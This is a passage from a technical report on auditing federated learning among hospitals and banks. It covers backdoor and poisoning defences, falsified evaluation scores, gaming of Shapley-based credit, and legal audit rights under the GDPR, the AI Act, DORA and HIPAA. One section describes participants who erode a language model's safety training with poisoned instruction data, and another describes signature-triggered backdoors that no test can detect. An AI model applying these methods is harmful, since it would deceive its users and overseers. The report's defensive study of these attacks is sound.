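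In tests on three image collections, ARGUS reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy on normal images stayed within 5 percentage points of that achieved by a perfect defence given the attackers' identities. ARGUS is mainly designed for triggers that are small patches in one part of an image, and all attackers in the threat model use the same trigger. A consortium with secure aggregation could not use ARGUS directly, because the method requires access to each hospital's model.

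### Sending the test to the data

Hospitals can run the same test and compare scores instead of voting. In *federated evaluation*, each hospital receives the model and the test software, runs them on its own records, and shares only the scores. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 scans across three hospitals, the highest plausible error rate is 0.03%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 scans. This assumes that future patients resemble the combined group of patients tested.

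MedPerf is an open framework that tests medical models in this way but doesn't train them. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) explains that a benchmark's creator registers containers (software packages) that prepare the data, run reference models and calculate the scores. An administrator must approve the benchmark before everyone can use the same test, often on clinical data the model has never seen.

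The people who design and approve the benchmark can strongly influence its result. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy will not show that a model fails for children. In a consortium, each hospital should be able to add tests for its own patients, and the server's operator should not have the final say over which tests count. The hospitals also need to review the test software before they run it, since it has access to patient records and could hide information about them in the scores.

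A hospital can also falsify its scores. Suppose the model makes 40 errors on A's 1,000 scans, 120 on B's 3,000 and 600 on C's 6,000, for a true combined error rate of 7.6%. If C reports 240 errors instead of 600, the combined rate appears to be 4.0%. C could also make its error rate look lower without altering the count, by leaving out difficult scans or testing on records the model has already learned from.

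To make this harder, each hospital can commit to its test records before it receives the model. An attested enclave can then show that the approved test ran on exactly those records, and an auditor can compare a sample with the original patient files. Without that comparison, C could commit to 6,000 easy or mislabelled scans and produce a valid attestation of a misleading score. The consortium should also publish each hospital's score separately, because an average can hide a false report or a hospital where the model works badly. Scores for very small groups need protection, since a single patient's result could reveal their diagnosis.

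### Language models that lose their safety training

Developers usually train a language model to refuse dangerous requests before organisations adapt it to their own work. Several organisations can adapt it together through *federated instruction tuning*, in which each trains the model on its own examples of requests and good answers.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) showed that dishonest participants can weaken the model's safety training by replacing their training examples with ones that teach unsafe behaviour, which they can generate automatically. The attack needs no trigger, so the damage can affect anyone who uses the model. The server cannot easily identify the attackers by comparing their models with those of honest participants.

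The proposed defence therefore repairs the shared model after training rather than looking for the attackers. The server generates examples of safe answers with a language model it already has, then trains the shared model on them. In the experiments, this undid much of the damage.

Repairing the model with extra training gives the server a new way to change it. A proof that the server combined the updates correctly does not cover this training, so the transcript should record the training examples, the settings, and the model before and after the repair. Participants can then check the repair and repeat their tests on the final model.

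One useful test is to give the original and adapted models the same dangerous requests and compare how often they refuse. If the original refuses 196 of 200 and the adapted model refuses only 150, the consortium should not release the adapted model. The test should also include harmless requests that sound similar, such as a doctor's question about a lethal dose, because a repair could make the model refuse too much. Participants should not see the requests in advance, or a dishonest one could train the model to refuse only those requests.

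### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Checking a model's outputs on test inputs cannot reveal the signature-triggered backdoor from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, because a tester would have to forge a digital signature to trigger it. At a typical security level, someone who tried a billion inputs per second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of succeeding, so more hospitals or larger test sets would not help. The proof that such testing fails assumes only that the signature scheme is secure.

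This result does not rule out every method in this section, because some use more than the model's answers. CrowdGuard examines the outputs of the model's internal layers, and ARGUS uses the model's parameters to search for patches. The paper's second result covers testers who can see the parameters and even the training data, but only for training methods that use randomly drawn features.

Both results also assume that a dishonest trainer produces the finished model. In federated learning, a dishonest server comes closest to this role. A single hospital controls only its own update, which the server averages with the others, and the paper does not prove that a hospital could plant an undetectable backdoor through that update.

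### Whether evidence about training can help

A consortium can try to rule out a backdoor by checking how the model was made instead of testing the result. To plant the second kind of undetectable backdoor, the trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and manipulate only the random numbers. If all hospitals contribute to the random seed and the trainer proves it used that seed correctly, the trainer can no longer choose those numbers.

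The same approach works against several other ways of planting a backdoor, but not against poisoned data such as hospital B's 150 altered tumour scans.

| How the backdoor enters | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The server changes the model after combining the updates | Proof of correct combination, linked to the hash of the released model |
| The trainer picks convenient random numbers | Proof that it used the jointly created seed |
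| A hospital submits an update that did not come from training | Proof of correct training on its committed records |
| A hospital trains correctly on scans it has mislabelled | None from the training process; someone has to check the scans |

Further training on clean records may weaken a backdoor even if no one has found it. Fenaux and colleagues found that this removed a simple backdoor planted by one of 20 participants, but not a more strongly embedded one. If a backdoor were based on digital signatures, the hospitals could not confirm its removal with ordinary tests, because the model would pass them both before and after the further training.

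## Verifying how credit for contributions is calculated

A consortium can use credit scores to divide payments, set voting weights or decide who receives the best version of the model. Some systems also turn scores into reputations, and Zhang and Yu note that participants with a good reputation are more likely to be included in the next round. A hospital with a wrongly low score could therefore lose money and the chance to earn a better score. Yet according to *Transparent Contribution Evaluation for Secure Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2021), earlier methods all assumed that the server would evaluate everyone honestly.

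### Credit by dataset size

The simplest rule gives credit in proportion to the number of records. Hospital B holds 3,000 of the 10,000 records in the running example, so it gets 30% of the credit. If B claims 30,000, the total appears to be 37,000 and B's share rises to 81%. The lie also gives B's update more weight in the shared model.

*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls misreporting the size of one's dataset a weight attack. A participant with very little data can do this without looking suspicious by claiming to have about as much as the others.

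One system that Zhang and Yu describe records the declared sizes on a blockchain, but this cannot make them true. A commitment to 30,000 records cannot make that number true either, so an auditor still has to compare it with B's own patient files.

Even an honest count does not show how useful the records were, so many researchers measure how much each participant improves the model.

### The Shapley value

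The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, is a rule for dividing the result of joint work. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and each is credited with the improvement at the moment it joins. The Shapley value is a participant's average credit over all possible joining orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

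Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants, $S$ is any group that does not include participant $i$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy gained by training with that group. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

In a separate example, unrelated to hospitals A, B and C, site 1 or site 2 alone raises accuracy by 10 points, and the two together raise it by 12. Site 3 adds nothing. In half of the possible joining orders, site 1 joins before site 2 and is credited with 10 points. In the other half, it joins after site 2 and is credited with the remaining 2. Its average credit is 6 points, as is site 2's, and site 3 gets 0.

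The credits add up to the full 12 points, a site that never helps gets nothing, and equally useful sites get equal credit. The Shapley value is the only rule with these three properties and a fourth, *linearity*, which means that if a score combines two tests, a site's credit combines its credits on each test in the same way.

### When one site enters twice

Now suppose site 2 registers a copy of itself as site 3. Whichever copy joins second adds nothing, but either copy can join before site 1.

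| Joining order | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 (copy of site 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 4.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Site 2's total rises from 6 to 7.33 and site 1's falls, although the model is no better. With nine identities, site 2 would get 9.2 of the 12 points.

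*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares the Shapley value with two other rules. The *Banzhaf value* averages the improvement from adding a site to each possible group of other sites, with equal weight for each group. *Leave-one-out* measures only how much accuracy falls when the site is removed from the full group.

| Rule | Site 1, before and after the copy | Site 2 with its copy, before and after | Total credit, before and after |
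|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 6 → 4.67 | 6 → 7.33 | 12 → 12 |
| Banzhaf | 6 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 12 → 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 2 |

Site 2 gains nothing from copying under the last two rules, but neither rule distributes all 12 points. If the consortium scales up the Banzhaf credits so that they total 12, site 2's total becomes 7.2 and it gains from copying again. Leave-one-out would also give no credit to two honest hospitals whose data happened to be interchangeable.

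A site can even increase its credit without copying anything. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) describe two providers whose data is useful only in combination, so each gets half the credit. If one divides its data between two identities and all three parts are necessary, each identity gets a third, and that provider's total rises to two thirds. They prove that no rule can give every registered identity its exact Shapley value and also prevent such gains.

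Burnat and Davidson propose grouping similar records and calculating credit for each group. In artificial tests with copied and slightly altered data, this reduced the attacker's payment from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest amount. But the method cannot detect a provider that splits its data without copying, because no two records look alike. In a consortium, someone would also have to compare records from different hospitals, which federated learning is supposed to avoid.

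Proofs about training do not help, because both copies can train correctly on real, committed records. The consortium has to establish who controls each member before admitting it. It should also decide whether a hospital group with several sites counts as one participant or several.

The same applies if members vote. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), a player who splits its votes between two identities increases its voting power by a third, but splitting them among five reduces it.

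### Approximations and the choice of test set

Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a separate model for every group of participants. Ten hospitals can form 1,023 groups, so the consortium would have to train more than a thousand models.

Most systems therefore reuse the updates from a single training run. In each round, the server combines the updates of every possible group, tests the resulting models and calculates Shapley values for that round. It then adds up each participant's values over all rounds. This still takes 1,023 tests per round for ten hospitals, but no extra training.

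All these scores depend on the test set. If site 3 is a children's hospital and the test set contains only adults, site 3 appears to add nothing, as in the first example. Now suppose children make up a fifth of a new test set, and site 3 raises accuracy on children by 30 points while the other two sites do not affect it. By linearity, sites 1 and 2 each get 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points, and site 3 gets 0.2 × 30 = 6. Changing only the test set moves site 3 from no credit to the most credit.

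If the consortium built the test set from records that its members supply, each member would have a reason to supply records that resemble its own training data.

### How much scores vary between methods

Credit also depends on how the server combines updates. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) carried out more than 20,000 federated training runs using eight common rules for combining updates, four image collections, and three or five participants. With three participants, switching rules could change one participant's share by as much as 50% of the total reward. Differences between ordinary federated averaging and the other rules reached 30%.

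They also compared the shares with dataset sizes, which they treated as the true contributions because nobody lied in the experiments. With very unequal datasets, federated averaging gave the worst-affected participant a share that was wrong by 5 to 14 percentage points on average. Krum, the defence that selects the most typical update, usually produced much larger errors, of up to 51 points. A consortium that adopts such a defence against poisoning could therefore miscalculate its payments.

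*FedRandom* (2026) finds no clear argument for any one method and suggests treating the different methods' results as noisy measurements and averaging them. Averaging can reduce random variation, but it cannot correct an error that all the measurements share, such as one caused by a test set that includes no children.

### What participants can check under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server never sees individual updates, so it cannot test groups of them. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that each participant can still test four models: the old shared model, the new one, the old one with only its own update added, and the new one with its own update removed.

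With three sites, these tests cover every possible group. Site 1, for example, can measure the accuracy of site 1 alone and of sites 2 and 3 together. If the sites share a test set and publish their results, anyone can calculate that round's Shapley values. With ten sites, the tests cover only 22 of the 1,024 possible groups, with the empty group included in both counts.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores that need only these tests. *Fair-Private* averages a site's improvement when it joins first and when it joins last, then scales the results so they add up to the total. In the original example, it gives 6, 6 and 0, the same as the Shapley value. But each site reports its own improvement and can exaggerate it.

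*Everybody-Else* instead calculates a site's score only from the other sites' reports. In the same example, it gives 4.5, 4.5 and 3, so site 3 receives a quarter of the credit despite contributing nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a small drawback for a method that prevents self-promotion, but a consortium that pays by score may disagree. A site can also lower the others' scores with a false report. In a test with six participants, each participant's report determined between 13% and 31% of another's score.

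Researchers compared several scores with exact Shapley values for nine participants on four image datasets. A rank agreement of 1 means two scores put the participants in the same order.

| Score | Average rank agreement | Works with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values added up over rounds | 0.966 to 0.996 | No |
| Fair-Private | 0.831 to 0.975 | Yes |
| Everybody-Else | 0.837 to 0.971 | Yes |
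| Leave-one-out | 0.483 to 0.749 | Yes |

Good rank agreement is not enough if scores determine payment, because shares of 1%, 2% and 97% rank three hospitals in the same order as shares of 32%, 33% and 35%.

### Calculating Shapley values on encrypted models

*Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) presents SecSV, a system that tests all the groups without revealing their models or the test records. Participants encrypt their models with *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. They split each test record into two random-looking shares and send one to each of two servers, which must not collude. The servers compute most of each prediction using the encrypted models and send intermediate results to participants, who decrypt them and carry out the steps that are hard under encryption.

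SecSV can also save time by skipping some tests. If two groups' models both classify a record correctly, SecSV counts their combined model as correct on that record without testing it. This assumption always holds for simple linear models and nearly always held for the other models in the experiments. The table shows times for five participants and ten rounds on one workstation. The last column is calculated from the reported speed-ups.

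| Task | Model | All tests | With skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Logistic | 2.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| News classification | Logistic | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | Small image network | 10.9 hours | 3.0 hours |
| RNA target prediction | Recurrent network | 21.4 hours | 9.7 hours |

Five participants form 31 groups and ten form 1,023, or 33 times as many. If the time grows in proportion, the digit network would take about 15 days with ten participants and no skipping. Processing the rounds in parallel can shorten this considerably.

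SecSV protects the data but does not prove that the score is correct. Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, so their threat model does not cover a server that announces a score of 4.67 instead of 6.

### Proving that the server applied the formula

A zero-knowledge proof could close this gap if the transcript contains commitments to the updates, the starting model and the test records. For each group, the server would prove that it combined the right committed updates, ran the resulting model on the committed test records and counted the model's correct answers. If the server publishes each group's accuracy, anyone can apply the Shapley formula.

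VerifBFL took 82 seconds to prove the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network. At that speed, three hospitals would need roughly ten minutes per round to produce seven such proofs, and ten hospitals would need roughly 23 hours to produce 1,023. Proving that the models were combined correctly would take additional time.

The hospitals can check some groups less carefully than others. With ten hospitals, the accuracy a hospital achieves alone has a weight of 1/10 in its own score, while the accuracy of any group of five has a weight of only 1/1,260 in anyone's score. The most important results are therefore the ones each hospital can test itself. The server could commit to the other results and then prove that a random sample of them is correct.

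The server has to see the updates to calculate these results, so this approach does not work with secure aggregation. An attested enclave could receive the updates instead and sign the scores together with hashes of everything it used.

### When a correct score is unfair

After site 2 enters its copy, a valid proof would confirm site 1's score of 4.67 points, because that is the correct Shapley value for three registered participants. A proof would also confirm a score of 0 for the children's hospital if the committed test set contained only adults. Members therefore need to agree on the test set, the formula and the list of participants before training, and have a way to challenge those choices later.

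Geimer and colleagues recommend studying how stable the scores are before changing the rule for combining updates. A consortium could also recalculate the scores with several reasonable test sets. If two hospitals keep switching order, paying one more than the other would be hard to justify. In Geimer and colleagues' experiments, when datasets were almost the same size, equal payment was closer to the size-based shares than Shapley values were under any of the eight rules.

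## Laws and standards that give participants audit rights

Most of the checks described so far depend on evidence held by another party. If the server leaves out hospital B's update and the server's operator refuses to hand over the transcript, B needs a legal right to see it. Several laws provide such a right, nearly always to a customer against its supplier. B's rights therefore depend on whether the operator counts as its supplier, and they are much weaker against hospitals A and C.

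### Auditing the server's operator under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must require the processor to give the controller the information that demonstrates its compliance and to "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". The controller can carry out the audit or appoint an auditor.

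So if a company runs the server as the hospitals' processor, each hospital should have this right in its contract. The same obligations apply to any subcontractor that handles the data, such as a cloud provider.

The audit covers the processor's duties under Article 28, such as keeping the data secure and confidential and deleting or returning it when the service ends. These duties don't include combining updates correctly, but the processor may use personal data "only on documented instructions from the controller". If the hospitals make the training specification part of those instructions, an operator that drops B's update or ignores the record counts has not followed them. B then has a good argument that the operator must give it the transcript and the proof of correct combination. The argument is weaker for credit scores, because dividing money between hospitals has little to do with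 protecting patients' data.

All this assumes that the operator is a processor. That depends on what it actually decides, whatever the contract calls it.

| Who runs the server | Likely roles | Who may audit whom under Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| A company hired to follow the hospitals' specification | The hospitals are controllers and the company is their processor | Each hospital may audit the company |
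| A company that helps decide what the model is for and also uses it | All are joint controllers | Nobody |
| A company that designs the project and dictates how the hospitals train | The company is the controller and the hospitals may be its processors | The company may audit the hospitals |
| Hospital C | All three hospitals are joint controllers | Nobody |

If a company hired as a processor uses the updates to build a product for other customers, Article 28(10) of the GDPR makes it a controller for that use.

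A consortium may ask hospital C to run the server because this is cheaper than hiring a company. But C helped decide why and how to train the model, so it would probably remain a joint controller while running the server. A and B would then not have the audit right they would have against an outside company.

Researchers disagree about who is the controller and who is the processor. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (2020) treats the operator as both. Its classification is meant for services whose participants are individual users training on their own data, and those users have no processor of their own to audit. It does not fit a consortium of hospitals well, because each hospital is already the controller of its patient records.

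In *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) warn that an operator that sets far-reaching requirements for local training and data handling could become the controller, and the participants processors. Article 28 would then let the operator audit the hospitals, but not the other way round. The hospitals seem unlikely to become processors if they agreed on the requirements together and use the model themselves. The risk is more realistic if a company designs the project and then recruits hospitals.

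### How masking can weaken the audit right

Article 28 applies only to personal data. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a European pilot study that analysed data with secure multiparty computation, a family of methods that includes secure aggregation. The exchanged values legally counted as pseudonymised, not anonymous, so they needed the same level of protection as in ordinary data sharing. The partners signed agreements similar to those for a multi-hospital clinical trial.

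An operator that receives only masked updates could still argue that it holds no personal data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. If the operator's argument succeeded, it would not be a processor, and the hospitals would have no audit right under Article 28, even though the operator could still leave out B's update.

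Stronger privacy protection can therefore leave a hospital with a weaker legal right to check the server. To avoid this, the hospitals can agree on an audit right that applies whether or not the updates are personal data. They should also check the current wording of the GDPR, since the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed amendments in the text of the GDPR.

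### Whether joint controllers can audit each other

Hospitals that decide together why and how to train a model are joint controllers under Article 26 of the GDPR. They must make an arrangement that divides their responsibilities, in particular who informs patients and who answers their requests. The arrangement must reflect each hospital's real role, and patients are entitled to know its essential content.

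Article 26 doesn't mention audits or inspections, and it doesn't require one controller to give another any evidence. Suppose the arrangement between controllers A and B makes B responsible for removing the records of patients who withdrew consent. A can enforce that duty if the arrangement is legally binding, but Article 26 doesn't entitle A to see proof that B removed the records.

The duty of accountability in Article 5(2) of the GDPR gives A a good reason to insist on an audit clause before joining. Every controller is responsible for complying with the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. A might argue that it cannot do this for the joint training without evidence from B. But the duty is a poor basis for demanding that evidence later, because it binds A and creates no matching obligation for B.

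Liability gives A another reason to want evidence. A patient can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, regardless of the terms of their arrangement. Under Article 82, a controller that shares responsibility for unlawful processing may have to compensate a patient for the entire damage, and can then recover the others' shares. To recover B's share, A would need evidence of what B did, and by then B would have little reason to cooperate.

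### What regulators can demand

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national data protection authority carry out audits, a power that joint controllers lack. Article 31 obliges controllers and processors to cooperate with the authority, and they must also show it their records of how they use personal data.

Two further duties produce useful evidence. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to test their security measures regularly. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, expressly including large-scale use of health data. The assessment must describe the measures that protect patients and demonstrate compliance. Neither article requires hospital B to show A the results.

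The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* is the most specific guidance from regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) published it in June 2025. Its summary says federated learning improves accountability and auditability, but the main text says only that it may help. The reason given is that controllers keep better control over access to their own data, which does not help one hospital check another.

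The paper is more cautious about integrity. It warns that a federated system has more models and data transfers to defend than a centralised one, and that participants' data is harder to check because nobody can compare it across sites. To detect poisoning, it suggests looking for statistical outliers among the participants' updates. It also recommends secure aggregation, which hides those updates, but does not explain how to find outliers among them once they are hidden. Proofs about the hidden updates are one way to do this.

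The paper does not settle whether the server's operator is a controller or a processor. It describes the technology factually and does not state an EDPS policy position, so a hospital could cite it in negotiations but could not enforce it.

### Evidence that a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not restrict the use of an anonymous model, so a consortium has a strong incentive to claim that its shared model is anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how those authorities should examine such a claim. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it: that someone could extract personal data from the model itself, and that someone could obtain it, even accidentally, by querying the model (EDPB, 2024).

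Authorities have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They have to weigh the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and any additional information an attacker may have. Authorities may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of a public one. A consortium falls in between, because every hospital has a full copy of the model and perhaps copies from all earlier rounds.

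The model in the earlier example, which exposes one patient in a thousand, would fail this test because the risk must be insignificant for *every* person.

The evidence that authorities should look for includes:

- the impact assessment and any advice from the data protection officer
- the measures taken during design and training, with the threats they address
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
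- the information given to organisations that will use the model, including remaining risks

The EDPB adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. If an authority cannot confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the controller has failed to meet its duty of accountability.

No hospital can produce all this evidence alone. If the anonymity claim relies on differential privacy, A must be able to show that B and C also added the agreed noise, or that the server did. The opinion does not give A a right to that proof, though A can reasonably refuse to call the model anonymous without it.

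### Who is the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including credit-scoring models and many diagnostic models that count as medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

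Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the organization or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In a consortium, the provider could be the operator, a joint company that the hospitals set up, or each hospital that puts the model into service.

Woisetschläger and colleagues point out that the Act has no equivalent of joint controllers. They argue that the operator should be the sole provider because the Act focuses on the design of the whole system, not on single processing steps. They acknowledge that this would make the operator responsible for training data it cannot inspect.

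This solution is convenient but does not fit every consortium. If the hospitals hire a contractor to run the server and then put the model into service under their own names, the definition applies to the hospitals. The consortium should settle whom the definition covers before training starts, because that determines who can demand information from whom.

Article 25(4) requires the provider and the suppliers of its tools, services or components to sign a written agreement specifying the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If hospital A is the provider, the operator owes it this assistance, and B and C may too if their updates count as components. If the operator is the provider, the hospitals have to assist it and gain no right to information under this provision. Because the parties negotiate how much access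 the provider gets, the Act supports an audit clause but does not guarantee one.

### What the AI Act requires about logs and poisoning

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, to help detect risks and monitor the system in use. A log of the scans a model has assessed would serve these purposes, but the article does not clearly require a record of training rounds. Information about training belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. The authorities can also request the logs, but other participants have no right to do so.

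Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. Hospital B's 150 altered tumour scans are a clear case of data poisoning. A manipulated update is a less clear case of model poisoning, because the Act describes that as an attack on pre-trained components used in training. The article also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", whereas B is an authorised member of the consortium. A careful provider would guard against both attacks anyway. But the provider answers to the authorities for meeting this requirement, so A could not use Article 15 to demand evidence from B.

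MediaLaws' *Federated Learning* argues that the data governance, bias and robustness duties for high-risk systems assume centralised training. A provider that cannot look at B's records needs another way to show that those records were suitable. Woisetschläger and colleagues therefore recommend terms and conditions that require participants to report on their data and training, supported by cryptographic tools. These terms would primarily serve the provider, and other participants would see the reports only if the terms also gave them access.

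### Banks and other financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial firms stronger audit rights than the GDPR does. It covers companies that supply these firms with digital services on an ongoing basis. This usually includes a company that runs a federated server for several banks, even if it handles no personal data.

If the service supports a "critical or important function", Article 30(3) requires the contract to include "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, an auditor it appoints and the financial regulator. These rights cover the supplier's performance, not only its compliance with data protection rules, so a bank could use them to check whether the server included the bank's update and applied the right weights.

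It can be hard to tell whether a training server supports a critical function. Suppose three banks train a fraud detector together. Losing the detector could seriously disrupt their payments, but if the server failed for a week, each bank could keep using the last model it received. The operator could therefore argue that the detector is critical but the training is not. For less important services, Article 30(2) requires terms on matters such as data locations, service levels and help after an incident, but it does not require a general audit right for the bank.

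An unrestricted inspection could also expose other banks' updates. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance. A proof that the server combined the updates correctly, or an attestation from its hardware, would work well because neither reveals individual updates.

DORA does not generally let participants audit each other, because a bank that only submits updates is hard to describe as a supplier of digital services to the others. But if one bank runs the server, DORA's recitals indicate that it counts as a supplier. The other banks could then have the right to audit it, even if all of them are joint controllers under the GDPR.

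### US health providers

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires a hospital to sign a contract with any *business associate*, meaning an outside party that handles identifiable health information on the hospital's behalf. The contract resembles the GDPR's agreement with a processor, but the business associate only has to make its "internal practices, books, and records" about this information available to the US health department, not to the hospital.

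The business associate must report any use of the information that the contract does not allow. The hospital must act if it learns of a pattern of serious violations, but HIPAA does not require it to monitor its business associates. A US hospital that wants to inspect the server therefore has to negotiate that right. In January 2025, the health department proposed requiring business associates to verify their technical safeguards in writing at least once a year, so hospitals should check whether the current rules include this.

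HIPAA may not apply to a federated server. If an expert determines that the risk of identifying patients from the updates is very small, the updates can count as de-identified, and the operator needs no business associate contract. Sharing data with a researcher for research does not make the researcher a business associate. Hospitals that train a model together are also not business associates merely because they belong to the same project.

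### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends regular assessments by independent experts or by staff who did not develop the system. It also recommends that organisations manage risks from suppliers' software and data. These general recommendations do not give anyone a right to another organisation's evidence.

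ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations that follow it to carry out internal audits at planned intervals. An organisation that wants a certificate must also let an outside body examine it. The standard is not specific to federated learning. If the server's operator holds a certificate, the hospitals know that the operator has procedures for managing AI, but not whether it combined the updates correctly in round 12.

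The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published guides to the architecture and applications of federated learning (IEEE 3652.1, 2020) and its trustworthiness (IEEE 3187, 2024), as well as a recommended practice for its privacy and security (IEEE 2986, 2023). Only full IEEE standards contain mandatory requirements, so none of these documents can impose an audit requirement. However, a consortium can make any of their recommendations binding by including them in its agreement.

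### Rights against suppliers and rights between equals

| Instrument | Who can check whom | Evidence owed | Can one participant use it against another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | A controller can audit its processor | Information that demonstrates compliance, and access for audits | Only if one is the other's processor |
| GDPR, Article 26 | Nobody | An arrangement that divides responsibilities | Only if the arrangement adds an audit right |
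| GDPR, Articles 5(2), 32 and 35 | Regulators can check controllers and, for security, processors | Proof of compliance, security tests, impact assessments | No |
| EDPB, Opinion 28/2024 | Regulators can check a controller that claims its model is anonymous | Documentation and results of attack tests | No |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | Authorities can check the provider | Logs, and evidence of protection against attacks | No |
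| AI Act, Article 25 | The provider can obtain assistance from its suppliers | Information and technical access, as agreed in writing | Possibly, if one is the provider and the other supplies a component |
| DORA, Article 30 | A financial firm and its regulator can audit a supplier of digital services | Access, inspection and audit for critical or important functions | Only if one supplies such a service to the other |
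| HIPAA contract | The US health department can check a business associate | Practices, books and records | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation audits itself, and a certifier may examine it | Audit results | No |
| NIST framework and IEEE guidance | Nobody | None | No |

The gap makes evidence much harder to demand for the four claims about participants in a round than for the three about the server. Hospitals can often obtain evidence for the server claims if the operator is their processor, and banks can if it is their supplier. But these instruments don't normally entitle hospital B to find out whether hospital A trained on the records it committed to or copied an old update. B has that right only if A agreed to it in the consortium's contract.

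## Audit rights in consortium agreements

What a contract can achieve depends partly on how the consortium is organised, because whoever runs the server holds most of the evidence.

### Who runs the server and who can be excluded

*The governance of federated learning* (Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025) draws on discussions with 15 experts from health, finance and energy. It derives a project's organisational form from three choices: whether the participants compete or collaborate, whether they use a central server, and who owns the finished model.

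They found two forms in use, in-house training and consortia. Google trains the models for its Gboard keyboard in-house. The medical projects FeTS, NCDC and RACOON are consortia, and FeTS, which works on tumour imaging, has data from 71 sites. They expect three more forms to emerge. The table's last column is inferred from who holds power in each form.

| Form | Who runs the server | Who decides | What this means for audits |
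|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | A member or a hired operator | The members together | Members have to agree to check one another as well as the operator |
| In-house | The owner of the model | The owner | Participants depend on the law, on what the owner grants, and on their own tests |
| Joint venture | A new company that the participants own | The owners, through the company | A minority owner needs an audit right that the others cannot vote down |
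| Third party | A neutral body, such as a central bank | The neutral body, within its mandate | The operator has less reason to cheat but can still make mistakes |
| Decentralised autonomous organisation | Software that follows rules on a blockchain | Whoever can change the rules | It may be unclear who is liable |

Barbereau and colleagues observe that whoever initiates a project usually controls it. They also note that accuracy eventually levels off, so each new participant adds less. This can weaken existing members too, because once the model works well, the others can manage without hospital B's data and B has less bargaining power. B should therefore secure its audit rights before training starts, and the agreement should stop the others from expelling B while an audit is under way.

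Some organisations may join with fewer rights. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda et al., 2026) tested a system that lets an additional hospital submit updates but not use the resulting model. On a public collection of tissue images, the hospital's updates raised the average detection rate for cancer-related tissue from 50.2% to 67.4%. The system signs a record of every decision to allow or refuse a request. But a hospital that is not allowed to use the model cannot test it for backdoors or memorised patient data, so its contract should require someone else to run those tests and report the results.

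### What published guidance offers

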